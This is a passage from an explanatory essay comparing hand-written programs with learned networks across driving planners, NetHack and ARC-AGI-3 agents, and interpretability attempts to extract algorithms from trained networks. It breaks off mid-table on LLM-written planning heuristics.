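*Mosaic* separates the contributions more clearly. At every step, the system gets one path from PDM-Closed and another from the hybrid version of FlowDrive. A hand-written check rejects any path on which the car would cause a collision within two seconds, and a scoring formula chooses between the paths that remain. If the check rejects both, the car makes an emergency stop.

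PDM-Closed and the FlowDrive hybrid each caused 25 collisions in the 1,118 tests when they ran separately with their original safety checks. Mosaic, which combines the two planners, caused 16 with its new safety check and 40 without it, so choosing the better-scoring path was not enough to make the car safe. With the new check, PDM-Closed alone caused 17 collisions and the FlowDrive hybrid alone caused 15, about as few as Mosaic. Combining them improved other parts of the driving and raised the overall score to 94.2, compared with 92.4 for PDM-Closed and 93.4 for the FlowDrive hybrid with the same check.

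Both planners contributed to the result. PDM-Closed had the better path in 28.8% of the steps and the FlowDrive hybrid in 18.6%, and the two scored equally in the rest. Running both took 2.0 seconds of computing time per test, compared with 1.4 seconds for PDM-Closed and 1.7 for the FlowDrive hybrid, which also needs a graphics processor.

Scores this high leave little room for further progress on these tests. Le Large and colleagues looked at all 16 remaining collisions and judged that no planner could have avoided ten of them. In some of those ten, the car was already colliding or about to collide when the test began.

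### More realistic traffic

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the Intelligent Driver Model in nuPlan's traffic with a network trained on recorded driving. The new traffic can change lanes, cut in and give way. The network controls the vehicles most likely to interact with the car being tested, and the others repeat their recorded movements. Peng and colleagues tested planners on 261 randomly chosen scenarios and 272 difficult ones.

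| Planner | Random, rule-based traffic | Random, learned traffic | Difficult, rule-based traffic | Difficult, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Replay of the human driver | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The simpler traffic had clearly helped PDM-Closed and hurt the networks. In the new traffic, PDM-Closed went from six points ahead of Diffusion Planner to eight points behind on difficult scenarios, but stayed two points ahead on random ones. RasterModel, an older learned planner, also did slightly worse in the new traffic, so learning from data did not guarantee a gain.

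The difficult set exaggerates PDM-Closed's weakness, because researchers chose scenarios where PDM-Closed did poorly. The new traffic may also favour networks that copy human drivers, since some vehicles still follow paths that fitted the original driver's behaviour. But the replay of the human driver scored much higher in the new traffic, which is good evidence that this traffic is more realistic.

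Some of PDM-Closed's failures came from missing features that people could add. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) presents an improved version called RAD, which searches the map for a route at every step instead of once at the start, considers neighbouring lanes, and relaxes some traffic rules when an obstacle blocks the way. In rule-based traffic, RAD scored 80.5 on the difficult set. On InterPlan, a separate benchmark with obstacles such as crashed and parked cars, it scored 72, compared with 54 for Mosaic and 42 for PDM-Closed.

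RAD is not purely hand-written, because its proposals include typical paths that the team extracted from recordings of human drivers. Even so, adding a planner based on a small language model, which scored 40 on its own, raised RAD's InterPlan score only from 72 to 74. Many of the "hard" cases therefore required a lane change more than a deeper understanding of traffic. However, RAD's progress depended on engineers finding what PDM-Closed couldn't do and writing code for it. Its score on the difficult set might also fall in more realistic traffic, as PDM-Closed's did.

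### Hand-written planning with learned perception

All these planners received the true positions of other vehicles. Look tested whether hand-written planning still works when a network has to find those vehicles. He used UniAD, a system from 2023 whose networks track vehicles, map the road, forecast movements and plan a path from camera images. He kept its perception and forecasts and replaced its final plan.

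Look built sixteen planners from textbook methods by combining four ways to choose a path with four ways to choose the car's movement along or near it. The best combination began with hybrid A\*, a version of A\* search that uses only curves a car can drive and checks whether the whole car fits past obstacles. An optimiser then adjusted the steering and acceleration over the next three seconds to minimise a penalty based on comfort, speed, distance from the path and closeness to other vehicles. An optimiser like this can get stuck on a poor solution, so the planner ran it from several starting guesses and kept the best collision-free result.

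Look tested the planners in HUGSIM, which turns recordings of real drives into realistic camera images and adds other cars. The score, from 0 to 100, multiplies the share of the route completed by the average quality of the driving. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 over 436 scenarios. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher and the rest lower. The best scored 41.8, and one with the same optimiser but a different path search scored 41.0. He had tuned the planners on other data and did not adjust them for HUGSIM.

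The gain depended on what the added cars did. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Added cars | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 | +18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 | +17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 | +15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 | +10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Several types | 21.1 | 30.9 | +9.8 ± 5.4 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 | +8.1 ± 3.0 |
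| Steering towards the car | 13.9 | 12.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

Across the 80 scenarios with a standing car, UniAD's planner hit the car 31 times and the textbook planner 13 times. In one scenario, with the car 20 m ahead, UniAD's planner drove into it after four seconds, while the textbook planner passed it on the left. The textbook planner's path search usually treated a standing car as an obstacle and went around it. For moving cars, its optimiser compared the planned position with UniAD's forecast at every moment and could slow down or leave more room.

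The textbook planner had no advantage when another car steered towards its own, because its exact collision check relied on UniAD's predicted positions, and UniAD did not predict the turn. The textbook planner also left the route more often at turns, where UniAD often failed to detect the branch of the road that the car needed to take.

The textbook planner's caution explains only part of its improvement over UniAD's planner. It accelerated more slowly, but it gained the most, 14.6 points, in scenarios where the two planners drove at similar speeds, and only 4.0 points where it was much slower. In 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so those collisions were due to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the cause could be either perception or planning.

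UniAD is no longer the strongest learned system. WA-JEPA, a newer network, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. It led the textbook planner by 8.8 points on the easy scenarios, which have no added cars, but trailed by 4.2 points on the second-hardest group. WA-JEPA has its own perception, so the difference between the totals doesn't show which system has the better planner. Look tested only UniAD's perception, and a hand-written planner might add less to a system with better learned planning. HUGSIM doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which makes it easier to go around obstacles.

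### Improving a planner with more practice

Learned planners can also improve on the cases where the textbook methods did well. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a camera-based network that learned from a GIGAFLOW-style planner while driving among other simulated cars. On HUGSIM, the network scored 14.6 points higher than a version trained only to copy recorded examples. When the car ahead braked and stopped, the network slowed and then steered around it. The other version had seen too few examples of the moments before such a stop to learn the same response.

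Gong and colleagues let a network drive and found its mistakes. At each point where recovery was still possible, they searched a fixed library of 4,096 short paths for a better one. They then trained the network on those paths, mixing in corrections from earlier rounds so that it would not forget them. After five rounds, its score on the difficult nuPlan set rose from 60.7 to 83.5 in non-reactive traffic and from 65.3 to 78.4 in reactive traffic. Extra training on recordings of human drivers in the same scenarios added only 0.1 points in non-reactive traffic.

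This supports Herd's view that a network can learn efficiently from experience, since nobody had to write a new driving rule for each mistake. But people wrote the procedure that found and scored the corrections, and Gong and colleagues tested the network on the same scenarios it had practised on. The result shows that the network can correct known mistakes, but not how well it would handle new ones.

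### What Waymo and Tesla say about their cars

Outsiders usually have to rely on what companies say about how commercial self-driving software works, since simulator results don't show it. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, said in late 2025 that its system is based on a large learned model. It says it trains large networks and distils them into smaller ones that can run in the car. The model produces explicit descriptions of objects and lanes as well as possible paths, and a separate layer checks those paths before the car follows them. This design resembles the hybrids that lead on nuPlan, although a checking layer may itself contain learned parts.

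Tesla said in release notes from 2024 that a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for driving on city streets. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said that the network takes in camera images and other sensor data and directly produces the commands that drive the car. He argued that it is hard to write code for human judgements such as whether to drive through a large puddle or briefly enter the oncoming lane to avoid it.

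Both accounts are companies' statements about their own products. They are evidence of what the companies chose to build, but not of how much each part contributes, because neither includes a test like Look's, in which only the planner changes.

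## Playing long and unfamiliar games: NetHack and ARC-AGI-3

Anyone can run a computer game thousands of times and change only the player. Unlike a chess program, a NetHack player sees only a small part of a dungeon that changes with every game, and ARC-AGI-3 players start without knowing the rules. Hand-written bots won the main public contest on NetHack by a wide margin, and no learned system appears to have beaten the winner in a like-for-like test since then. On ARC-AGI-3, a hand-written search program was well ahead of LLMs in 2025, but the best LLM score rose from below 1% to over 60% during 2026.

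### Why NetHack is hard

NetHack is a turn-based game from 1987 that draws its dungeon with letters and symbols. The player must go down through about 50 levels, find the Amulet of Yendor and carry it back to the surface. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) list the main difficulties in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*. The game generates a new dungeon every time, contains hundreds of types of monster and object, and leaves many events to chance. When a character dies, the player must start again from the top. A winning game takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

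Much of the necessary knowledge is also hard to discover by playing. A floating eye, for example, never attacks, but hitting it with a sword can paralyse a character long enough for something else to kill the character. People usually learn such facts from other players' guides.

One hand-written bot, BotHack, had won NetHack before 2021, but *LuckyMera* (2023), a paper presenting a toolkit for building NetHack bots, explains that BotHack relied mostly on an exploit that no longer works. Hambro and colleagues knew of no bot that had ever won version 3.6.6, which they used for their contest.

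### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

The contest took place at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and had separate prizes for hand-written and neural entries. It received 631 submissions. In the final round, each submission played 4,096 games with different characters, from the strong Valkyrie to the weak Tourist. The organisers ranked entries by number of wins and then by median score. No entry came close to winning a game, so median score decided the ranking.

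Hand-written bots took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of RAPH, the best neural entry. RAPH was itself a hybrid. Hand-written code decided when to eat, explore or fight, and did everything except the fighting, which accounted for most of the points. A network trained by trial and error did the fighting. When a monster came into view, the network chose among 19 actions, using features of the map and the monsters that hand-written code had extracted.

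A winning game scores at least 12,200 points, and 20,000 wins by human players averaged 6.98 million points. The NetHack community would consider a score of 5,300 just above a beginner's. But most people who play NetHack never get far, and *Dungeons and Data* (2022) ranks AutoAscend just within the top 15% of about 48,000 human players by mean score.

The score also rewarded some behaviour that doesn't help win the game. Several entries kept weak characters on the first level, where the monsters are less dangerous, and some ended a game early once they had enough points. Hambro and colleagues recommended that future contests measure progress differently.

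### How AutoAscend chooses an action

AutoAscend first turns the screen into an explicit record of every level it has visited, including the items, traps, stairs and the age of each corpse. A hand-written controller then picks a strategy, which is a routine for one purpose such as exploring or finding food. More urgent strategies interrupt less urgent ones, so fighting interrupts exploring when a monster appears, and emergency healing interrupts fighting when the character is badly hurt.

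In a fight, the bot uses a hand-written formula to score 34 possible actions and takes the one with the highest score. Thirty-two of them are moving, striking, shooting or zapping a wand in one of eight directions. The other two are waiting and writing "Elbereth", a word that scares off many monsters. The formula for damage comes from NetHack's code and the players' wiki.

AutoAscend has three rules for food. The character eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full. If there are none and it is hungry, it eats rations from its bag. If it starts to faint, it prays, but never within 500 turns of its last prayer. The AutoAscend team found that these rules helped weaker characters most. Even so, the character fainted from hunger in 93% of games, and about a third of all deaths happened while it was unconscious.

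*Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024) describes the bot's overall plan. The bot stays on the first level until the character reaches experience level 8, then goes down quickly. It also uses many smaller tricks, such as dipping a long sword into a fountain to obtain Excalibur. It did best with Valkyries. About one in 20 of them scored more than 30,000, and some reached dungeon level 10.

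The organisers thought the bots won because their programmers could write what they knew about NetHack directly into strategies. A person can quickly plan code for a goal such as "find Minetown", but a network that learns from points must find a long series of useful actions by chance before it gets any sign that they were useful. Networks also found it hard to connect an early action with its effect thousands of steps later. Nobody had a good way to give a network the contents of the NetHack wiki.

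The contest therefore compared amounts of game knowledge as much as methods. Programmers writing bots could look up which monsters not to touch, whereas most of the networks had to learn this from dying in the game. Neural teams also put in human knowledge, but less directly. Kakao Brain, second in the neural track, gave its Tourist extra reward for killing monsters with thrown objects and its Wizard for killing them with spells. It trained each network for 10 billion steps, using 16 graphics processors in total. The hand-written entries often had many thousands of lines of code.

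AutoAscend's developers saw "huge potential" in replacing their formula for fighting with a trained network. RAPH had already learned this part. The change would resemble the one Stockfish's developers made when they replaced their evaluation rules with a network and kept the search.

### Networks that imitated AutoAscend

AutoAscend can play as many games as researchers want, so they can also train networks to imitate it. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) recorded about 110,000 of its games, with more than 3 billion steps, and trained networks to predict its next keypress. This conversion went from a program to a network, the reverse of __RicG__'s, and every network scored well below AutoAscend.

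Recording which of AutoAscend's eleven strategies had chosen each keypress helped. The mean score rose by 40% when a network first predicted the strategy and then used a separate set of output layers for it. Larger output layers without this information brought no gain. Adding a transformer to the network and training it further by trial and error each improved the score again, but AutoAscend still scored clearly higher. Piterbarg and colleagues concluded that more recorded games would not be enough to close the gap.

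Each network trained for only 48 hours on one graphics processor, far less than large networks usually get. The networks also received only the screen as input, while AutoAscend based its actions on its record of earlier levels and identified items. A network would have had to rebuild that record from tens of thousands of screens. The result is good evidence that explicit memory and separate strategies suit NetHack, but we can infer little from it about what a much larger network could learn.

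### LLMs with a library of coded skills

LLMs have probably read the guides that NetHack players use, so they should have less to discover than the networks of 2021. Even so, they play badly. *BALROG* (2024), a set of games for testing LLMs, measures how far a character gets:

progress = max(P(win | deepest dungeon level), P(win | highest experience level))

Both probabilities come from human games. A character that never gets past the first level of either kind scores 0%, and a win scores 100%. A score of 2% means that about one in 50 people who got that far went on to win. The best LLM in the original test, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%.

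One reason may be that LLMs normally choose every keypress. Throwing a dagger takes three, and crossing a room can take dozens. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls et al., 2026) tested this with CodeHack, a library of 78 hand-written Python skills such as "explore", "fight_melee" and "pickup_armor". The LLM chooses a skill, and code carries it out until it is finished, the character loses health or a new enemy appears. The study tested 14 LLMs with single commands, with skills, and with both.

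| Average over 14 LLMs | Single commands | Both | Skills only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

Skills cut the cost by 86% because the LLM made about a fifth as many decisions. GPT-5 accounts for most of the spending in these averages, but the cost for the other 13 models together still fell by about 83%. GPT-5 was also the best player. Switching from single commands to skills raised its progress from 1.78% to 4.64% and the share of games in which it reached dungeon level 4 from 3% to 84%.

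GPT-5 got much further once code handled the keypresses, which suggests that its main problem was not a lack of knowledge about NetHack. But the skills also contain some knowledge of the game, such as how to search for hidden doors, so we can't tell from the test how much of the gain came from that knowledge and how much from handling the keypresses.

A fixed skill library is bound to leave something out. In one game, a vault guard told GPT-5 to drop its gold, but CodeHack has no skill for that. After several failed attempts with other skills, GPT-5 used single commands to drop all 650 pieces and follow the corridor out, then resumed exploring. AutoAscend has a routine for this situation because its developers anticipated it. GPT-5 found the solution without one, though slowly, and even with skills it remained far from winning.

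Training the model to choose skills also helped, and the explicit skills made the learned part easier to train. Qwen-3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, made 1.49% progress with skills before training and 4.36% after trial-and-error training. When it first learned from games played by a larger model, it reached 5.25%, about the same as GPT-5 without any practice. With single commands instead of skills, trial-and-error training raised its progress only from 0.29% to 1.94%.

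### AutoAscend and current LLMs

*AUTOMEM* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists BALROG's leaderboard results for several frontier models. Gemini 3 Pro leads with 6.8%, and the others score 2.6% or less. Each model played only five games, and Gemini's result has a standard error of 3.2 points, so one lucky game could explain much of the lead. The list doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

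Nobody appears to have published AutoAscend's result on the same measure, and the game scores can't settle the question. GPT-5 with skills averaged 1,279 points, while AutoAscend's median in the contest was 5,300. But CodeHack limited games to 5,000 steps, and AutoAscend's typical game lasts about 28,000. Cupiał and colleagues also used only Valkyries, which would favour GPT-5 because the contest included every role.

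The closest thing to a direct comparison is an older study by Jeurissen and colleagues, in which GPT-4 Turbo played 20 games as a Valkyrie and AutoAscend played 100 in the same role. AutoAscend did far better, even though GPT-4 Turbo could use coded skills that included AutoAscend's exploration method. The result is probably weak evidence about the best LLMs of 2026, but a claim that they have overtaken AutoAscend would still need a direct test.

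At GPT-5's prices, a test of 4,096 games would cost about $206,000 with single commands or $26,000 with skills, even with the limit of 5,000 steps. AutoAscend has no model costs because it makes its decisions with ordinary code.

### Games without instructions

In NetHack, an author can study the rules for years before writing a bot. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games designed to prevent this. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains how they work. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press direction keys, click on cells or undo a move, depending on the game. The player isn't told what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to complete a level. In the game FT09, for example, the player has to work out by clicking that small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it.

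A preview of ARC-AGI-3 appeared in summer 2025. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an agent that plays it without any training. The agent divides each screen into objects and tries the most noticeable ones first, which leaves perhaps a dozen sensible clicks instead of 4,096. It treats every distinct screen as a point in a graph and every action it has tried as an arrow to the screen that followed. When it has tried everything on the current screen, it takes the shortest known route to a screen with an untried action, tries that action and adds the result to the graph.

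This agent solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six games. It came third on the private leaderboard, well ahead of agents based on the best LLMs of the time. Many of the LLMs' failures came from losing track of what they had already tried, which a graph can record without error.

Such a search is practical only if a level has few possible screens. Ten switches that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, but 20 give more than a million. The agent's map of one level is also of little use on the next because the screens are new, whereas a person who has understood the rule can apply it straight away.

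The full benchmark, released in March 2026, penalises long searches heavily. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for a completed level:

score = min(1, (human actions / AI actions)²)

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing the game for the first time. A program that needs twice as many actions as that person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. An LLM can reason at length before each action without losing points. Because of this formula, the graph-search agent's 30 levels can't be converted into a score on the full benchmark.

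### The rise of LLM scores in 2026

People given no instructions solved all 135 games, but the best LLM at launch scored 0.37%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tests models with a standard harness, a program that sends them the screens and passes their actions to the game. The table compares results from the standard harness with the scores GPT models got when they could also use OpenAI's features for managing a long history.

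| Model | ARC Prize's standard set-up | With OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Alberto wrote in July, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, that humans reliably score above 90%, and the same essay gives the scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, gives Astra's standard result, and EconoTimes (2026) gives both of Astra's scores.

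The right-hand column shows how much the score depends on the program around the model, called the harness. In July, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from what remained. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old parts of the history instead of cutting them off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two settings tripled the model's score without changing its weights. The gap in the table is larger, probably because ARC Prize measured the 7.8% separately. In one game that OpenAI gives as an example, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings, while no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first.

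François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, considers such settings fair if any customer can use them and the company didn't develop them for the benchmark. He objects to harnesses that contain knowledge about the games. By that standard, both columns measure a general system. The standard set-up is still better for comparing models from different companies. It doesn't test weights alone, though, because in September it let Astra carry forward notes the model had selected.

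Memory had also been the graph-search agent's advantage. A programmer decided what that agent recorded and how it used the record, whereas an LLM chooses what to write down. The explicit part of the system has become more general, and the learned part now makes more of the decisions.

Astra's standard result cost $26,000 in model use. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* describes a search method that needs no LLM, so it must be far cheaper to run. Such a search may still be sensible for small puzzles where extra actions carry no penalty, but it is a bad choice when each action is slow, expensive or impossible to undo.

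### Expert knowledge, search and general learning

Stored expert knowledge has so far helped most in NetHack. Its rules stay the same from game to game, so a fact about floating eyes that someone writes down once is useful in every dungeon. The ARC-AGI-3 preview rewarded systematic exploration, which needs no knowledge of a particular game. The full benchmark rewards players who learn a rule from a few actions and use it on later levels.

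The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-designed harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) mentions other harnesses that do well on the public games, but anyone can study those games in advance. AutoAscend's code would be as useless in FT09 as the hand-designed harness was on the unfamiliar game.

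Some of the LLMs' gains may also come from stored knowledge. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

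ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to better reasoning and notes that the model turned some puzzles into algebra, which no earlier model had done. Better reasoning and practice on similar puzzles could both have contributed. Practice would make the result weaker evidence of general intelligence, but the model would still have learned something that carries over to games it hasn't played. Neither AutoAscend nor the hand-made harness can carry over to new games unless someone rewrites it.

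## Turning a network's skill into a program

A program like AutoAscend has to be rewritten before it can play a new game, and an AI system could do the rewriting. It might read an algorithm out of a trained network's weights, as in __RicG__'s scenario, or write new code and keep whatever scores best in tests. Reading the weights has so far produced complete programs only for small networks with simple tasks. Writing and testing new code has produced programs that match or beat strong rivals in planning, board games and scheduling, but apparently none that competes with networks at open-ended vision or language.

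### A network that adds by rotation

Modular addition works like a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 50 + 80 gives 17, because 130 is one full turn plus 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on this task and worked out how it got its answers in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). __RicG__ cited this network in his argument with Herd.

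The network has about 227,000 weights and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised those pairs and got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

The trained network first turns each number into waves:

a → cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/113

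These two values give a point on a circle, and adding 1 to a moves the point k/113 of a turn. The network uses five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It then combines the waves for a and b using two standard trigonometric identities:

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)·cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)·sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa)·cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)·sin(wₖb)

This turns the point for a through the angle for b, which has the effect of adding the two numbers. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score of roughly

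score(c) = Σₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

and picks the highest. When c is correct, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so all five cosines equal 1. If the waves have equal weight, the correct answer to 50 + 80 therefore scores 5. With only the first wave, the wrong answer 25 would score 0.998, almost as much as the correct 17. But two of the other four waves give 25 a negative score, so its total is only 1.4.

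Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer with short trigonometric expressions. The loss rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change. When they kept only the parts of the units' outputs that matched the identities above, the loss fell by 77%. The network already made hardly any errors, so this gain has no practical value, but it is good evidence that the formulas describe what the network does and leave out only noise.

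For one sum, the network performs about 280,000 multiplications. A program that followed the same method, with the sines and cosines stored in tables, would need about 1,150. But the usual program is

answer = (a + b) mod 113

which takes one addition and at most one subtraction. Translating the network's method into code therefore makes it about 240 times cheaper, and recognising that the method is just modular addition makes it hundreds of times cheaper again. People could take the second step because they already knew a better algorithm. For a skill that nobody knows how to program, extraction might provide only the first saving.

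The analysis also doesn't transfer easily. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the wave method is specific to modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention, the part of a transformer that compares its inputs, can learn the same task in a different way. The wave method does appear in other kinds of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures, though the task was still modular addition.

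### Automatic extraction

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one small network. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built MIPS, a system that automates the whole process. MIPS works on recurrent networks, which keep a set of numbers as their running memory.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task perfectly, then rewrites its weights in a simpler form that gives the same results. Next, it records the network's memory states as the network runs and checks whether they form separate clusters. A network that adds two binary numbers, for example, has four clusters, which MIPS represents as two bits, one for the current digit of the answer and one for the carry. MIPS lists the next state for each combination of state and input, searches for the shortest formulas that fit the list, and puts them into a Python program.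 For binary addition, the resulting program uses the usual method of carrying a 1. The team could then prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which is much harder to prove about a network.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 small tasks involving lists of bits or whole numbers. It wrote a fully correct program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to guess each rule from a pair of example lists, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, so the two methods together solved 43.

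The researchers had excluded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so MIPS had a perfect network for each of the 30 tasks it failed, including finding the largest number seen so far. In some of these networks, the memory states were too noisy to form a clean table. Others stored information as continuous quantities, which MIPS could not convert.

Larger networks would also make part of the search much slower. MIPS tries every way of matching clusters to combinations of bits. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. A better search could avoid some of this work. But the largest network in the test had a memory of only 81 numbers, while an LLM keeps thousands of numbers for every token it reads.

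### Addition inside a language model

In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of its LLM Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a more readable stand-in for part of the network, made up of 30 million features that each respond to something fairly specific. They then traced which features led to a given answer.

To get 95 from 36 and 59, Claude used two routes at once. One estimated roughly how large the sum was. The other found the last digit from something like a stored table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1. A model's own explanation is therefore an unreliable guide to the algorithm in its weights.

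Other LLMs seem to add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, also from 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three models with 6 to 8 billion weights arrange numbers along a spiral and add them by rotation, much like the modular-addition network. An ordinary processor's addition instruction works better than either method.

Anthropic's method is more interesting for skills that nobody can yet program, but it is far from complete. The researchers said it gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a smaller model, a stand-in of the same kind predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The stand-in also has many more features than there are units in the layers it replaces, so it makes the network easier to study but not smaller or faster.

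*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from November 2025, describes small language models that OpenAI trained to be readable by keeping almost all their weights at zero. The researchers could then isolate the few connections that handled a simple task, such as closing a piece of quoted text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. However, these models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks with similar ability. The more explicit system was therefore slower, which is the opposite of what __RicG__ predicted.

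### Bushnaq's case for rewriting LLMs

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher then at Apollo Research, was more optimistic in a public debate in September 2023. He expected that researchers would find algorithms inside LLMs that nobody knows yet, and that understanding them would let researchers write a decent language model in Python without training a network.

Bushnaq's main argument was that networks work on data they have never seen. A function with as many adjustable parameters as there are training examples can fit them all and still be useless on anything new. He compared GPT-3 to a polynomial with 175 billion coefficients, which would act as a lookup table and fail on new text. GPT-3 can handle new text, so he concluded its function must be much simpler than its list of weights suggests. He agreed that part of an LLM just stores facts, but thought researchers could separate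 this part and treat it as a database.

Bushnaq thought little of existing interpretability research and considered the modular-addition network the only convincing case of complete reverse engineering. He thought researchers were studying the wrong units. Someone trying to understand a web browser by watching a processor would get nowhere by asking what each transistor means, and would do better to recover the program code first. He expected a similar translation to exist for networks.

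His argument is good evidence that trained networks contain regularities, but it doesn't show how short the resulting program would be. Engineers often store an LLM's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16, with little loss of quality. This shortens the description by three quarters but leaves a network of the same shape, with billions of weights. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, more than its number of weights, so it could generalise well and still need most of its weights. As with perfect chess, a shorter program might also take longer to run.

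Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, Bushnaq's opponent in the debate, said that linguists have never managed a complete description of language. He also mentioned a study of how GPT-2 completes a sentence with "John" or "Mary". The researchers' explanation of that one task was long, and it did not account for all of the model's performance. Segerie added that even a short program might be impossible for people to understand, and that it would be easier to have LLMs write new programs than to extract them from trained networks.

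Bushnaq replied that LLMs could write only programs that human programmers could write, and no programmer knew how to write GPT-3. This was a reasonable answer in 2023, but it is weaker now that LLMs have helped discover algorithms that people had missed.

Bushnaq and others have since developed ways to split a network's weights into simpler parts, which they first tested on small artificial networks. No published work appears to have replaced more than a tiny share of an LLM with ordinary code without losing performance. The closest result in vision is still the ConvNeXt experiment, in which formulas replaced less than 2% of the weights in a typical block with little loss of accuracy. Many LLMs now call a program for exact arithmetic, but they still contain the weights they would otherwise use.

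### Planning heuristics in Python

An LLM can also write a program without anyone looking at its weights. Corrêa and colleagues had one write heuristics to guide classical planners. They gave it the rules of a domain, two example tasks, two heuristics for other domains and a list of common mistakes, and asked for a Python function that estimates the distance to the goal. For each of eight domains, they generated 25 functions, tried each on training tasks with a five-minute limit per task, and kept the one that solved the most.

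They then tested the chosen functions on 720 new tasks, most of them much larger than the training tasks. The biggest block-stacking task in the test had 488 blocks, compared with 29 in training. The table compares the functions written by DeepSeek-R1 with three alternatives. The first is a standard heuristic in the same Python planner. The second is the standard heuristic with the highest total in Fast Downward, which is written in C++ and runs much faster. The third, also in Fast Downward, uses a statistical method to learn a heuristic for each domain.

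| Domain (90 tasks each) | Standard, Python | Best standard, C++ | Learned, C++ | Written by R1, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 | 44 | 72 | 66 |
| Childsnack | 17 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Floortile | 10 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Miconic | 74 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
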